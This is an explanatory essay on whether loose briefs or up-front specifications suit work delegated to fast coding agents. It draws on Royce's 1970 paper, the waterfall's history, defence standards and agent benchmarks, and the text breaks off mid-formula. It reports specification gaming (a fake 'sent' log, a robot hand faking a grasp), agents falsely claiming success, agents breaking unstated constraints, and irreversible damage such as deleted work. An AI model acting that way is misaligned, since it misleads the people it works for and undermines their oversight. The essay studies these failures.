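# Up-Front Specification and Iterative Requirements Discovery in Work Delegated to Fast AI Agents

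## The choice, the terms and the argument for a loose brief

Up-front specification and iterative discovery are two ways of telling someone else what to build. In up-front specification, the person requesting the work decides what it must do before building starts. In iterative discovery, that person makes a short request, looks at the result and corrects the request, often several times, until the result is right. Most projects mix the two. Software engineers have argued about the right mix since the 1970s, when a wrong guess about what a customer wanted could waste months of programming.

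The argument has returned because the builder may now be a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects software with little human intervention. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) describes such an agent as a large language model combined with a "coding harness", the surrounding program through which the model edits files and runs commands. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent works and whose wishes decide whether the result is right. Because the agent can deliver a working version in minutes or hours, the principal can see a wrong version and ask for another the same afternoon.

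Many developers already work like this. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages from 899 developers to AI assistants inside their code editors. The developers mostly refined the results turn by turn and seldom described a complete task at the start. The sample leans towards small personal projects and excludes command-line agents, which people tend to give larger tasks. The findings also describe what developers usually do, which may not be what works best.

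*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) distinguishes three ways of delegating the same task. The user can give the agent everything at the outset, add requests one at a time and leave the debugging to the agent, or add requests one at a time and also report what is broken. Both the second and the third are "turn by turn", but defenders of short requests usually mean the third.

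### The terms, and a clinic's text messages

A small clinic loses hours every week to patients who forget their appointments. Its manager asks a coding agent for a program that texts patients the day before they are due. This is a loose brief, a short request that leaves important choices to the builder. The manager has not mentioned cancelled appointments, patients who have opted out of text messages, or what time the messages should go out.

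A requirement is something the delivered work must do or a condition it must meet, whether or not anyone has written it down. The clinic has at least four requirements and has stated one. A specification is a written statement of requirements the builder must satisfy. The clinic's could have four lines: text every patient with an appointment tomorrow, skip cancelled appointments, skip anyone who has opted out, and send between nine in the morning and six in the evening.

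An increment is a working addition to the product that someone can try and judge on its own. Scrum.org, which teaches the agile method Scrum, adds in *What is an Increment?* that each increment must work with all earlier ones. The clinic's first increment might text one invented patient, and the next might handle cancellations. Rework means changing or replacing something already built because it was not what the principal wanted. For example, the agent does rework when it moves the program's messages from three in the morning to ten.

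An acceptance test is a check, agreed with the principal, that decides whether an increment does what the principal asked. For the clinic, the test is that the program sends exactly seven texts when there are ten appointments tomorrow, two of them cancelled and another for a patient who has opted out. If the test counts texts by counting the lines marked "sent" in the program's log, a program that writes "sent" seven times and contacts nobody will pass.

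That is specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated request or its tests while missing what the principal wanted, whether or not the agent intends to. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected examples from agents that learn by reward. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The definition also covers the program that texts people at three in the morning, since the brief didn't say when to send the texts. The manager will hear about those texts within hours, but the false log can go unnoticed until somebody asks why patients are missing as many appointments as before.

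### Waterfall, plan-driven and agile

In a waterfall process, a team finishes each phase before it starts the next: requirements, design, code, tests. Textbooks usually trace this model to a 1970 paper by Winston Royce. "Plan-driven" is a wider term for any process in which people fix the requirements and a plan early and then follow them, even if they deliver in stages. Such processes can be elaborate. V-Modell XT, a German standard that Ververs and colleagues mention, defines dozens of roles. "Agile" covers methods in which a team works in short rounds, shows working software early and lets the requirements change as it learns. Agile teams have few roles, but in Scrum only the Product Owner decides the requirements.

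The usual statement of the agile position dates from February 2001, when seventeen people met in Utah. According to *The Agile Manifesto*, from the Project Management Institute (PMI), they agreed that the problem was the heavy, document-driven approach that most companies followed. *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001) ranks individuals and interactions above processes and tools, working software above comprehensive documentation, customer collaboration above contract negotiation, and responding to change above following a plan. The signatories also wrote that "there is value in the items on the right", meaning the lower-ranked items, so a team can write specifications and still agree with the manifesto.

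The companion text, *Principles behind the Agile Manifesto*, is more practical. It recommends that teams welcome new requirements even late in development and deliver working software every couple of weeks to every couple of months, the sooner the better. It also calls for business people and developers to work together every day. A coding agent can cut the time between deliveries from weeks to minutes, but the business still has to make someone who knows it available every day.

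### The argument for a loose brief

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs:

1. The principal cannot know much of what they want until something exists to look at.
2. Rework is now cheap.
3. Agents can turn successive corrections into a working whole.
4. Faults, gamed ones included, come to light in later rounds.
5. Someone entitled to judge the work looks at it in time.
6. Nothing irreversible happens first.

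Therefore a loose brief is safe. "Safe" means that the principal ends up with what they wanted, without spending too much time or money and without lasting harm along the way. The argument needs all six premises to be true, and each supports a different part of it.

A loose brief differs from a careless one because it rests on the claim that people discover what they want through building. If the manager could list every requirement in five minutes, it would be sensible to do so and avoid building the wrong versions. Ball argues in *Building Software Is Learning*, a note to the team behind the coding tool Amp, that this almost never works for anything new, because the person who asked looks at the result and realises that they meant something else. Ball makes exceptions for bug fixes, copies of existing features and work from a specification. Rao's *Intentions have a surprising amount of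 detail* offers an explanation, which is that each stage of the work creates new decisions that nobody could have settled at the start. In Elegant Hack's *I’ll Know It When I Build It*, someone who gave Claude rough requests for an app describes noticing some wants only on seeing that the result lacked them. The clinic's manager might learn from the first live week that patients reply to the texts and that nobody reads the replies.

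Learning by building is worthwhile only if failed versions take little time and money to produce. In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison says that a few hundred lines of clean, tested code used to take most developers a day or more, and that much of the profession's planning and estimating exists to protect that expensive time. With agents, Willison writes, new code has become "almost free". Willison therefore advises trying an idea even if it may not be worthwhile, since at worst the developer checks ten minutes later and finds that the result did not justify the computing bill. If rework still took as much developer time as it once did, every misunderstanding would waste that time, and the old reasons for planning would still hold.

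Each correction must also preserve what already works. When the manager asks the agent to skip patients who have opted out, the agent may rewrite the part that selects appointments and include cancelled ones again. Engineers call it a regression when a later change breaks something that worked. If each correction undid an earlier one, the manager would never get the intended result. Defenders of a loose brief point to agents that test their own work. Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning, describes in *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* building a typing-practice app for a child. The agent worked for about an hour without help and opened the app in a web browser several times to check it.

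A correction also depends on someone seeing the fault and complaining about it. The fourth premise therefore has to cover gamed work, which passes whatever check is already in place. Krakovna and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome has been achieved than to specify it. For example, a manager who could never have written a good test can still notice that a phone on the desk received no text message.

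Noticing a problem is different from deciding what the product should do about it. A receptionist may spot that a patient got a reminder for a cancelled visit, but the manager has to decide whether such patients should hear nothing or get an invitation to rebook, and has to do so before the agent has built much on the wrong answer. According to Ng's letter, the agent may build and test a new version roughly every few minutes, while the developer reviews the product at intervals of tens of minutes to hours, and feedback from outside users takes at least hours and sometimes weeks.

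The last premise is needed because fixing the program later cannot recall a text message it has already sent. If the first version is used with real patients, a reminder about a sensitive appointment may reach a phone that a relative reads. Defenders can cite *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 16,118 episodes from real sessions in which developers objected to what an agent had done. About 90% of the episodes led only to extra effort and lost trust. In eleven, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history or deleting unsaved work. The count includes only the faults that developers noticed and complained about in writing.

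The working habits of Peter Steinberger, a developer whose writing Ververs and colleagues studied, come close to meeting all six conditions. He admits to making "woefully under-spec" requests for work on user interfaces. He then watches the browser update as the agent builds, and he queues further changes. Steinberger is the principal, he checks the work immediately and can see most of what matters on the screen, and a badly placed button harms nobody before it is fixed.

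### The argument against it

An opponent of the loose brief can accept that people discover what they want by building, and that code now takes little effort to produce, but still object that each round may add work that looks right but isn't, faster than anyone can check it.

An agent seldom stops when it finds a gap in the brief, and instead fills it with something plausible. Tang and colleagues found that agents had misread the developer's intent in 27% of the episodes, and that in 44% of those misreadings the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and the agent built an endlessly scrolling list. Agents also reported their own work wrongly in 23% of the episodes, typically by claiming success that the developer's next message contradicted. A principal who relies on a quick demonstration and the agent's summary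 may not notice these errors.

Later rounds build on the error. Suppose the clinic has the program with the false log. In the second round, the manager asks for a monthly count of reminders, which the agent takes from the log. In the third, the manager asks for a fee for patients who miss an appointment after a reminder, and the agent uses the log again to decide whom to charge. Both additions do what the manager asked, but the clinic now charges patients for missing appointments even though it never sent them reminders. The original fault is also harder to find, because the monthly report makes the reminders appear to work.

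Speed makes this worse whenever checking is slower than the agent's work. If the agent settles *p* consequential choices in a round and the principal can check only *c* of them, then *n*(*p* − *c*) choices remain unchecked after *n* rounds. With thirty choices a round and time to check twelve, ten rounds leave 180 unchecked, and a fast agent may finish those rounds in an afternoon. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, makes the same point about queues, writing that when input grows faster than throughput, the result is "an accumulating failure". Ronacher's example is OpenClaw, an open-source project created by Steinberger, which had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that earlier teams avoided the problem because juniors wrote code more slowly than their seniors could read it, so reviewers kept up without anyone planning for it. If that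 is right, short rounds succeeded in the past partly because people wrote code slowly.

A loose brief may also make each check take more effort, since a reviewer needs something to compare the work with. In "vibe coding", a developer states the intent in a chat and iterates on the output. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this intent disappears with the session, so colleagues cannot review it and later agents cannot read it. Willison has written that code takes much less effort to review when it began from the reviewer's own specification. His essay on how easy code has become to produce supports the case for a loose brief, but it also distinguishes new code from good code, which still takes much more effort. Good code has to solve the right problem, and somebody has to have confirmed that it works.

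Human review can also fail. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was trained on a grasping task using human judgments of its attempts. It learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. In that case, the rounds of feedback taught the agent to look successful. A coding agent in a clinic's chat session may not learn this way, but its principal also approves work based on what appears on the screen.

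The low rate of lasting harm may owe a great deal to people who were watching closely. In Tang and colleagues' study of failures, the logs show a fault being resolved in only 9% of episodes. The developer had to push back in 91% of those resolved cases, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%. The researchers doubt that such close watching can keep up as agents take on longer work in the background.

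## What Royce's 1970 paper said and how the waterfall got its name

Advocates of planning and advocates of short rounds both cite a nine-page paper that Winston Royce gave at an engineering conference in August 1970. Textbooks credit Royce with the waterfall, while many agile writers say he was warning against it. He had spent the previous nine years working mostly on software for planning and commanding spacecraft missions, and he warned that a major redesign late in a project could be very costly. If he also told his colleagues to build something to find out what the customer wanted, his paper is strong early evidence for the first premise of the loose brief.

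### The paper, figure by figure

Royce's *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* starts with two steps, analysis and coding. He thought these were enough when the program was small and its builders would also run it. The clinic's reminder program meets only the first condition, because the agent builds it and the manager runs it.

Figure 2 shows seven steps for developing a large program for a customer, arranged in a downward sequence: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. Figure 3 adds arrows from each step back to the one before it. The team can return from program design to analysis, for example, but should rarely need to go back further. Royce liked this arrangement because the range of possible changes narrows as the work goes on, and the team always has a firm earlier position to fall back on.

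Figure 4 shows why Royce did not trust the process. One arrow runs from testing back to program design, skipping a step, and another from program design to the software requirements. Nobody can exactly calculate timing, storage or the movement of data in and out of the machine, and the team first measures them during testing, near the end. If the finished program is too slow, the team has to redesign it rather than patch it, and the new design may conflict with the requirements. The project is then back where it started, and Royce warned that its schedule, cost or both could overrun by up to 100 per cent. He worried much less about mistakes in the mathematical analysis because, in his experience, a minor change to the code fixed them.

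Royce proposed five additions. The first is a preliminary program design before the analysis begins, in which designers divide up storage and running time "even at the risk of being wrong". If the computer is too small for the job, the team finds out while it can still revisit the requirements.

The second is more documentation than most programmers would write voluntarily. Royce estimated that a buyer could control a $5 million hardware purchase with a 30-page specification, but would need about 1,500 pages for software at the same price. He argued that until coding begins, the documents are the design, and without them there are only people thinking and talking. When he reviewed a project whose documents were seriously deficient, his first recommendation was to replace the managers and stop all other work until the documents were adequate.

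The third addition, "do it twice", applies when a team is building a kind of program it has never built before. The version the customer receives should then be the second one, at least in the critical areas. Royce suggested spending 10 months of a 30-month project on a pilot, or perhaps three months of a 12-month project. The pilot runs the whole process in miniature. Its builders look for the trouble spots, model them and some alternatives, and ignore whatever is straightforward. The manager can then replace guesses about timing and storage with measurements. Royce valued this because he thought human judgement in these matters was always far too optimistic.

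Royce's fourth recommendation concerns testing, which uses more of the project's resources than any other phase and comes when the team has the fewest alternatives left. He wanted specialists who had not designed the program to do much of the testing. He also wanted a second person to read every piece of analysis and code, and the team to test every logical path through the program at least once. He insisted on testing every path even though he knew some people considered it nearly impossible.

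The fifth addition is to involve the customer formally at three points after the requirements are complete. Royce had noticed that people interpret a design differently even after agreeing on it, and he thought it was risky to leave the contractor alone between requirements and delivery.

### Two popular readings

Wheeler (2018), in *The Waterfall Model*, gives a clear version of the agile reading. According to Wheeler, Royce described the simple sequence, said it is "risky and invites failure", and recommended against it, but careless readers copied the diagram and skipped the text. Wheeler is right that Royce rejected the bare sequence. Royce's closing remark that the "simpler method" had never worked on large projects refers to the sequence without his five additions. But Royce kept the order of the steps, and his additions include a great deal of paperwork. The sentence Wheeler quotes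 begins "I believe in this concept", and on the same page Royce calls the approach "fundamentally sound" and introduces the additions as the way to remove most of its risk.

Bossavit, in *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, makes much the same correction but argues that "risky" refers only to Figure 2, the version without any feedback. That is hard to accept, because the remark comes straight after Royce's discussion of Figure 3, the version with feedback, and he illustrates the danger with Figure 4, in which problems spread beyond neighbouring steps. His objection covers Figure 3 too, because feedback between neighbouring steps doesn't help much if the team first learns during testing that its design won't fit the machine.

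On the other reading, Royce was an early supporter of iteration. Larman and Basili (2003), in *Iterative and Incremental Development*, find "hints" of it in his advice to build twice, though they add that this is clearly not iterative development in the classic sense. Royce's son Walker, who helped to develop iterative methods in the 1990s, made a stronger claim. He told them that his father "was always a proponent of iterative, incremental, evolutionary development" and had written within the constraints of government contracting. He may well be right about his father's opinions, but the paper contains little evidence of them.

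Bossavit argues the opposite, that Royce never allows the two requirements phases into a loop. This is correct for "do it twice", where the pilot begins at preliminary design, after the requirements are complete. Saravanos (2025), in *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model*, likewise draws the two-pass version with the requirements outside the second pass. "Never" is too strong for the whole paper, though. Figure 4 shows a return to the software requirements, but as the expensive accident that Royce wants to prevent. The first addition is a better counterexample, because Royce expressly says there that the team can redo the iteration with the requirements if the early design proves wrong or the computer too small.

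Royce's customer reviews are harder to classify. He wanted the customer's "insight, judgment, and commitment", and a customer who shows insight may well ask for changes. But he says the purpose is for the customer to have "committed himself" before final delivery, and he doesn't explain what should happen when a customer realises at a review that the original request was a mistake.

The paper thus supports building a first version to learn about the machine, but offers little support for building one to learn what the customer wants. A pilot of the kind Royce described would have shown the clinic whether the program could send 500 texts before the office closed, but it would not have been designed to find out whether patients with cancelled appointments should get a text.

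### How the caricature arose

Engineers were drawing software development as a sequence of steps well before 1970. In June 1956 Benington, in *Production of Large Computer Programs*, described the nine phases that a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used for SAGE, an American air-defence system. The phases ran from an operational plan through three levels of specification to coding, testing and evaluation. He estimated that a program of 100,000 instructions took at least 18 months, filled 15,000 pages and cost about $55 per instruction. Coding still exposed inconsistencies, so the team had to revise the detailed specifications and occasionally the operational ones.

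When a journal republished the paper in 1983, Benington added a foreword explaining that the team had built an experimental prototype before starting those nine phases, a fact he had left out of the original. The prototype had 35,000 instructions and performed the basic functions of air defence. He now called the idea of specifying everything before writing any code "terribly misleading and dangerous". He also guessed, decades after the project, that growing the system gradually from the prototype would have halved the cost of development. The prototype is more important than that guess, because it shows that one of the earliest published sequences of phases came after a working version that its diagram doesn't show.

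The word "waterfall" does not appear in Royce's paper. Bell and Thayer used it as praise in *Software Requirements* in 1976. They worked at TRW, the defence contractor where Royce also worked, and credited him with the concept. They presented his paper as a readable explanation of an approach already in two military standards, MIL-STD-490 and MIL-STD-483. That approach used separate documents for the system's requirements, design and code. Bossavit concludes that TRW used Royce's paper to explain and justify existing practice, which is nearly the reverse of the story that his paper created it.

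Bell and Thayer reported evidence that writing requirements first was difficult. They studied a university class in which one group of students expanded a one-paragraph request for a student employment system into 48 pages of requirements, and a second group tried to design the system from them. Senior TRW staff thought the document was better than most, but the designers recorded 32 problems in it. Their teacher, Barry Boehm, estimated the real number at more than 50, or more than one per page. Nobody built the system, so the class never found out which other requirements would have failed in use.

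Boehm, who was also at TRW, did a lot to spread the diagram. According to Bossavit, Boehm used Figure 3 to organise a 1976 survey of software engineering without crediting Royce, and several early authors called the diagram "Boehm's waterfall". Bossavit searched Google Scholar for citations of Royce's paper and found very few before 1987, nearly all by TRW authors. In 1987 Boehm arranged for the International Conference on Software Engineering to reprint Royce's paper alongside Benington's.

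Boehm had recently introduced the spiral model, an iterative method that puts the riskiest questions first, and in 1987 he wrote that Royce's prototyping step was "compatible with the waterfall model". Bossavit finds this wording odd because, if Royce's paper defines the waterfall, prototyping is already part of it. Once writers had separated prototyping from the waterfall, they could cite Royce for a rigid sequence and present iteration as the modern fix. Citations rose sharply after the reprint and again around 2001, when agile methods were becoming popular.

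### The defence standards

DOD-STD-2167, the Department of Defense's *Defense System Software Development*, dated 4 June 1985, does not cite Royce's paper. In the usual story, Pentagon officials took the naive diagram from that paper, missed his warnings and made it compulsory through this standard. The standard's list of references includes MIL-STD-490 and MIL-STD-483, but the entry for publications from outside government is "None". Its authors could still have known Royce's diagram.

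The standard also doesn't prescribe a single pass through its six phases, which run from requirements analysis to final testing. Near the beginning, the Department of Defense describes software development as "usually an iterative process". Several iterations may run at the same time, each producing a different version, and the phases within an iteration typically overlap. The standard calls this the "incremental build" approach.

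It was much stricter about requirements. The contractor had to define a "complete set" of requirements for each major piece of software and present them at a formal review. Once the contracting agency approved them, they became a baseline that the contractor could change only through a formal procedure. A contractor could therefore deliver in increments, but had to settle what each piece of software should do before designing it. In the clinic example, the manager could receive the program in four versions but would have to approve the rule on cancelled appointments before the first.

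Larman and Basili report a conversation with the standard's principal creator, who regretted making it a strict waterfall and recalled that he had not heard of iterative development at the time. That is hard to reconcile with the standard's description of incremental builds. He may have misremembered, or someone else may have written that passage.

Contemporary critics saw DOD-STD-2167 as a waterfall. The Defense Science Board (1987), which advises the Defense Department, published a report that September from a task force under Frederick Brooks, who doubted that anyone could specify a satisfactory system in advance. The task force described the standard and a related directive, 5000.29, as the best thinking of 1975. It complained that the directive "essentially forbids" prototyping before the specification is fixed, and that a draft revision of the standard still reinforced a "specify-then-build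 approach". The task force proposed that competing contractors write specifications and build early prototypes, which the intended users would try out to discover requirements. A single contractor would then build the full system from the validated specification.

The revision, DOD-STD-2167A, followed on 29 February 1988 and kept the title *Defense System Software Development*. Its foreword leaves the choice of method to the contractor and mentions rapid prototyping as an example. The listed activities "may overlap", and the contractor may apply them iteratively. This permission seems to have had a limited effect. Larman and Basili write that many readers still saw a preference for the waterfall because the milestones consisted of documents. Wheeler writes that "a variety of factors" made iteration difficult.

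The next standard was the first to explicitly allow the requirements to stay open. MIL-STD-498, the Department of Defense's *Software Development and Documentation*, replaced 2167A on 5 December 1994. According to one of its notes, when a team develops a system in several builds, the system's requirements "may not be fully defined until the final build". In an accompanying example, software requirements are analyzed in each of a project's four builds. The notes are not mandatory, however, so a cautious contracting officer could still ask for all the requirements at the start. In 2018 the Defense Science Board's *Design and Acquisition of Software for Defense Systems* was still urging the department and its contractors to adopt continuous iterative development.

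The department's way of buying software did not change as quickly as the standards did. A contract that pays for approved documents gives the contractor a reason to finish them early, whatever the standard permits.

### Iterative projects of the same years

Some very large government projects were working in rounds while officials were rewriting these standards and for years beforehand. The table gives figures from Larman and Basili, who collected the cases from published accounts and participants' recollections.

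| Project | Period | Iterations | Up-front specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mercury, NASA's first crewed space programme | from 1958 | half a day each | not stated |
| Command and control for the first US Trident submarine | from 1972 | four, of about six months each | significant |
| Army Site Defense, against ballistic missiles | from 1972 | five | significant |
| LAMPS, a Navy helicopter-to-ship weapon system | mid-1970s | 45, of one month each | not stated |
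| Space Shuttle main flight software | 1977–1980 | 17 in 31 months | not stated; requirements changed during the work |

The Trident project combined the two approaches. Its software had more than a million lines, and IBM's Federal Systems Division faced a penalty of $100,000 for every day of late delivery. The team wrote a large specification first and then built the software in four rounds. Feedback changed some of the requirements, and the project manager, Don O'Neill, also valued the rounds for controlling complexity and risk. The System Development Corporation mixed the approaches in a similar way on an air-defence system it built between 1977 and 1980, even though the project was officially supposed to follow a single-pass standard.

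The requirements for the Shuttle's software changed while the team was writing it. The project's engineers still regarded the waterfall as the ideal when they described the work in 1984, but they said they could not apply it strictly to the whole system. They applied it to small parts in turn, in rounds that averaged about eight weeks.

The clearest case of iterative discovery is a much smaller project. In 1975 Basili and his colleague Joe Turner reported on a family of compilers, programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. Their team developed the base system in 17 iterations over 20 months. They examined each version from the point of view of users and developers, then changed the requirements for the programming language as well as the design.

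These cases show that teams could build large and dangerous systems iteratively decades before agile methods had a name. They are weaker evidence that iteration worked better than planning. Larman and Basili chose their examples to show that iterative development had a long and successful history, and they did not compare them with similar projects that had used a single pass. Some of the praise also comes from people at the companies that built the systems. Harlan Mills of IBM, whose own division built LAMPS, wrote that all 45 deliveries were on time and under budget.

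Project Mercury comes closest to the pace of a coding agent. Its programmers finished an iteration every half day, at a time when computers were scarce and slow. They also wrote tests before each small addition and held a technical review of every change.

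## Whether requirements can be known before anything is built

The pilot that Royce proposed in 1970 starts from finished requirements. In the 1980s several prominent engineers argued that nobody could finish the requirements that early, because people learn part of what they want by having the software built. The first premise of the argument for a loose brief is the same claim.

### Why requirements might emerge

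Daniel McCracken and Michael Jackson gave the most far-reaching version of this argument in their 1982 article *Life-Cycle Concept Considered Harmful*. In the central passage, which Ralph quotes in *Toxic Concepts in Systems Analysis and Design*, they argue that developing a system changes what its users think is possible, teaches them more about their own work and often alters that work. They conclude that nobody can fully state a system's requirements in advance, "not even in principle".

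Suppose the clinic's reminders prompt many patients to cancel on the afternoon before their appointments. The clinic now has free slots to fill every evening, and the manager wants the program to offer them to people on the waiting list. No earlier interview could have uncovered this requirement, because the reminders created the evening openings. But the argument shows only that any early list of requirements will be incomplete, and it may be missing very little. The clinic's patients had opted out of text messages long before anyone thought of the program, so an interview could have uncovered the need to handle opt-outs.

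In the same year, William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued that specification and implementation inevitably intertwine. *Weaving together requirements and architecture* (Nuseibeh, 2001) cites them and explains that a program's architecture, or overall structure, can prevent designers from meeting some requirements, while the requirements limit which architectures will work. In Nuseibeh's "Twin Peaks" model, a team develops both at once, in increasing detail, but keeps its description of the problem separate from its description of the solution.

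For example, the clinic's appointment system might export its list only once a day, at noon, so a patient who cancels at two could still get a reminder. The manager has to choose between sending a few wrong texts and paying for a live connection, but this choice comes up only after someone has examined the appointment system. They can do that without building the reminder program. Nuseibeh also makes an exception for well-defined problems and strict contracts, and says it is an open question which kinds of requirements are more stable than others.

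In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, who led the Defense Science Board's task force a year later, wrote that clients usually don't know which questions they must answer and have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. He considered even a request to copy the old manual system too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. Part of the trouble is that software has no natural picture. A client can spot an omission in a building's floor plan but will struggle to imagine how a complex program will behave. Brooks concluded that a client, even with a software engineer's help, cannot specify a modern product "completely, precisely, and correctly" before building and trying some versions.

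Brooks's remark about the engineer is aimed at anyone who thinks clients only need to be asked better questions. He offered no data for it, and the word "completely" makes his claim easy to defend. A specification that omits one requirement in a hundred is incomplete, but that doesn't justify writing only one sentence. Brooks recommended extensive work between client and designer, using prototypes that perform the main functions and mostly ignore exceptions. Such a prototype could help the clinic's manager judge the wording of a reminder, but it would be much less useful for discovering an exception such as the rule about patients who have opted out.

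Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, also from 1986, give seven reasons why nobody derives a program from its requirements the way a mathematician derives a theorem from axioms. The first combines two problems: clients do not know exactly what they want, and they cannot tell the designers everything they do know. The other six are that:

- designers learn facts during the work that invalidate earlier decisions;
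- people cannot keep all the details in mind;
- outside events force changes;
- people make mistakes;
- designers bring favourite ideas with them;
- organisations reuse software written for other purposes.

The paper is only partly an argument that requirements emerge during development, because designers' mistakes and favourite ideas would spoil a design even if the client supplied a perfect list of requirements.

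### The case for finding out first

Parnas and Clements nevertheless want a team to start with a requirements document. They advise following the ideal process as closely as possible and "faking" the rest, by writing the documents the team would have produced if everything had happened in the right order. When a fact is unavailable, the writers mark the gap and the designers assume that this part will change. When someone finds an error, the team corrects the document and everything that depends on it. The team also records the alternatives it rejected and why. Parnas and Clements compare faking the process to the way mathematicians publish a polished proof instead of retelling how they found it.

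One of their reasons applies to delegated work. Without a requirements document, programmers make decisions about requirements by accident while designing, often without knowing much about the application. They also complain that most requirements documents don't cover partial failures, which leaves those decisions to the programmer. If the clinic's texting service is down all morning, the program could send the reminders late or drop them. An agent will choose something, and the manager may never learn that there was a choice.

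Their evidence is a 1978 requirements document for the software of the A-7E military aircraft. Years after the software entered service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and engineers used it to describe what a change could affect. Parnas helped write it, and a single success doesn't prove the method. But the document could hardly have stayed useful for so long if most requirements had kept changing.

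A defender of planning can also argue that many "unknown" requirements are existing facts that nobody asked about. Parnas and Clements write that finding the detailed requirements may be the hardest part of design because the information is seldom in one well-organised place. They add that users can rarely write the requirements document themselves, so developers should draft it and have users review it.

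Writing requirements down can also expose contradictions, such as one in the clinic's four-line specification. If a patient rings at half past six to book an appointment for nine the next morning, the first line requires a text that evening and the last line forbids it. A careful reader can find the conflict before the agent writes any code. The student designers in Bell and Thayer's study found problems in much the same way.

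Surveys confirm that missing requirements cause trouble, but they do not show why the requirements are missing. *Preventing incomplete/hidden requirements* reports a survey of 14 organisations in Austria and 74 in Brazil, which used both plan-driven and agile processes. Respondents in both countries named incomplete or hidden requirements as one of their most critical problems. These are practitioners' judgements, and "incomplete" covers both requirements that nobody mentioned and ones that nobody could have foreseen.

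Field research on 19 large projects by Bill Curtis and colleagues also gives some support to both sides. Larman and Basili's *Iterative and Incremental Development* quotes their conclusion that developing large systems is at least partly "a learning and communication process". Requirements that people have to learn emerge during the work, but somebody already knows the ones that just need to be communicated.

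Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that starting with either a specification or a prototype can work because the implementation is then the second time someone thinks carefully about the problem. They proposed that this may matter more than the other features of either method. If so, a fast agent could remove some of the benefit, because a manager who types one sentence and receives a program ten minutes later has not yet thought carefully about the problem. The first version can replace a specification only if the manager then studies it.

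### Four kinds of missing information

Both sides can be right because they are often talking about different kinds of missing requirements. A brief can omit a requirement for four reasons, and each calls for a different method.

**The builder can infer the requirement.** An agent that reads the clinic's appointment records can see the field marked "cancelled" and work out that patients with cancelled appointments should not get a reminder. It can discover the noon export in the same way. The best method is to let the agent investigate and then list its assumptions for the manager to correct. Without the list, the manager can't tell a sound inference from a guess.

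Sometimes the principal knows a requirement and would state it if asked. For example, a manager may know that text reminders to patients must not name the psychiatric department, because some patients share a phone with relatives, but not think to mention it. One question would reveal the requirement. Reviewing a working version might not, because a text that names the department looks fine on the manager's own phone.

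**The principal knows the requirement but cannot put it into words.** The manager wants the messages to sound like the clinic and can't explain what that means, but would reject three out of five drafts at a glance. Nuseibeh, borrowing Barry Boehm's phrase, calls this "I'll Know It When I See It". The way to discover such a requirement is to show people examples. Sample messages on paper are enough to judge tone, but a receptionist may have to try a working version of a screen to judge whether it suits a busy front desk.

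**Nobody knows the requirement before use.** The evening list of free slots is an example, since the manager would learn that it was needed only after patients started responding to reminders. The suitable way to discover such a requirement is a limited trial, perhaps with one doctor's patients for two weeks, in which somebody watches what the patients and staff do.

A gap in a brief looks the same whatever its cause, so it makes sense to try the methods in order of effort, starting with checking the records, then asking, then showing examples, and only then running a trial.

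### What agents do with missing and ambiguous information

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope when a brief leaves out something its author knows. They adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote a complete brief for each. They also wrote six worse versions of each brief, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. The context includes the inputs and other facts the agent needs, and the constraints are the limits on what it may do. In one task, the complete brief asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to deliver.

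Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per brief, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task and obeyed all of its constraints, including any the brief left out.

| Brief | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
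| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in all three categories. Missing constraints are the most worrying for a loose brief, because agents finished about as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule that the brief had not mentioned. A principal who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the violations. That result is partly a product of the test, because the researchers put restricted tools within the agents' reach, and ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to break rules.

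Agents often failed to make up for unclear context. They processed about 60% more text than with a complete brief, probably because they were searching for and comparing sources, yet succeeded in only about a quarter of runs. A model's success with complete briefs was also a poor predictor of its success with bad ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete briefs, but came fourth and fifth on average across the six worse versions of the brief.

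Agents could ask for clarification, but nobody answered. To estimate what answers would have been worth, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under the complete brief. The estimated success of a run is

(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*,

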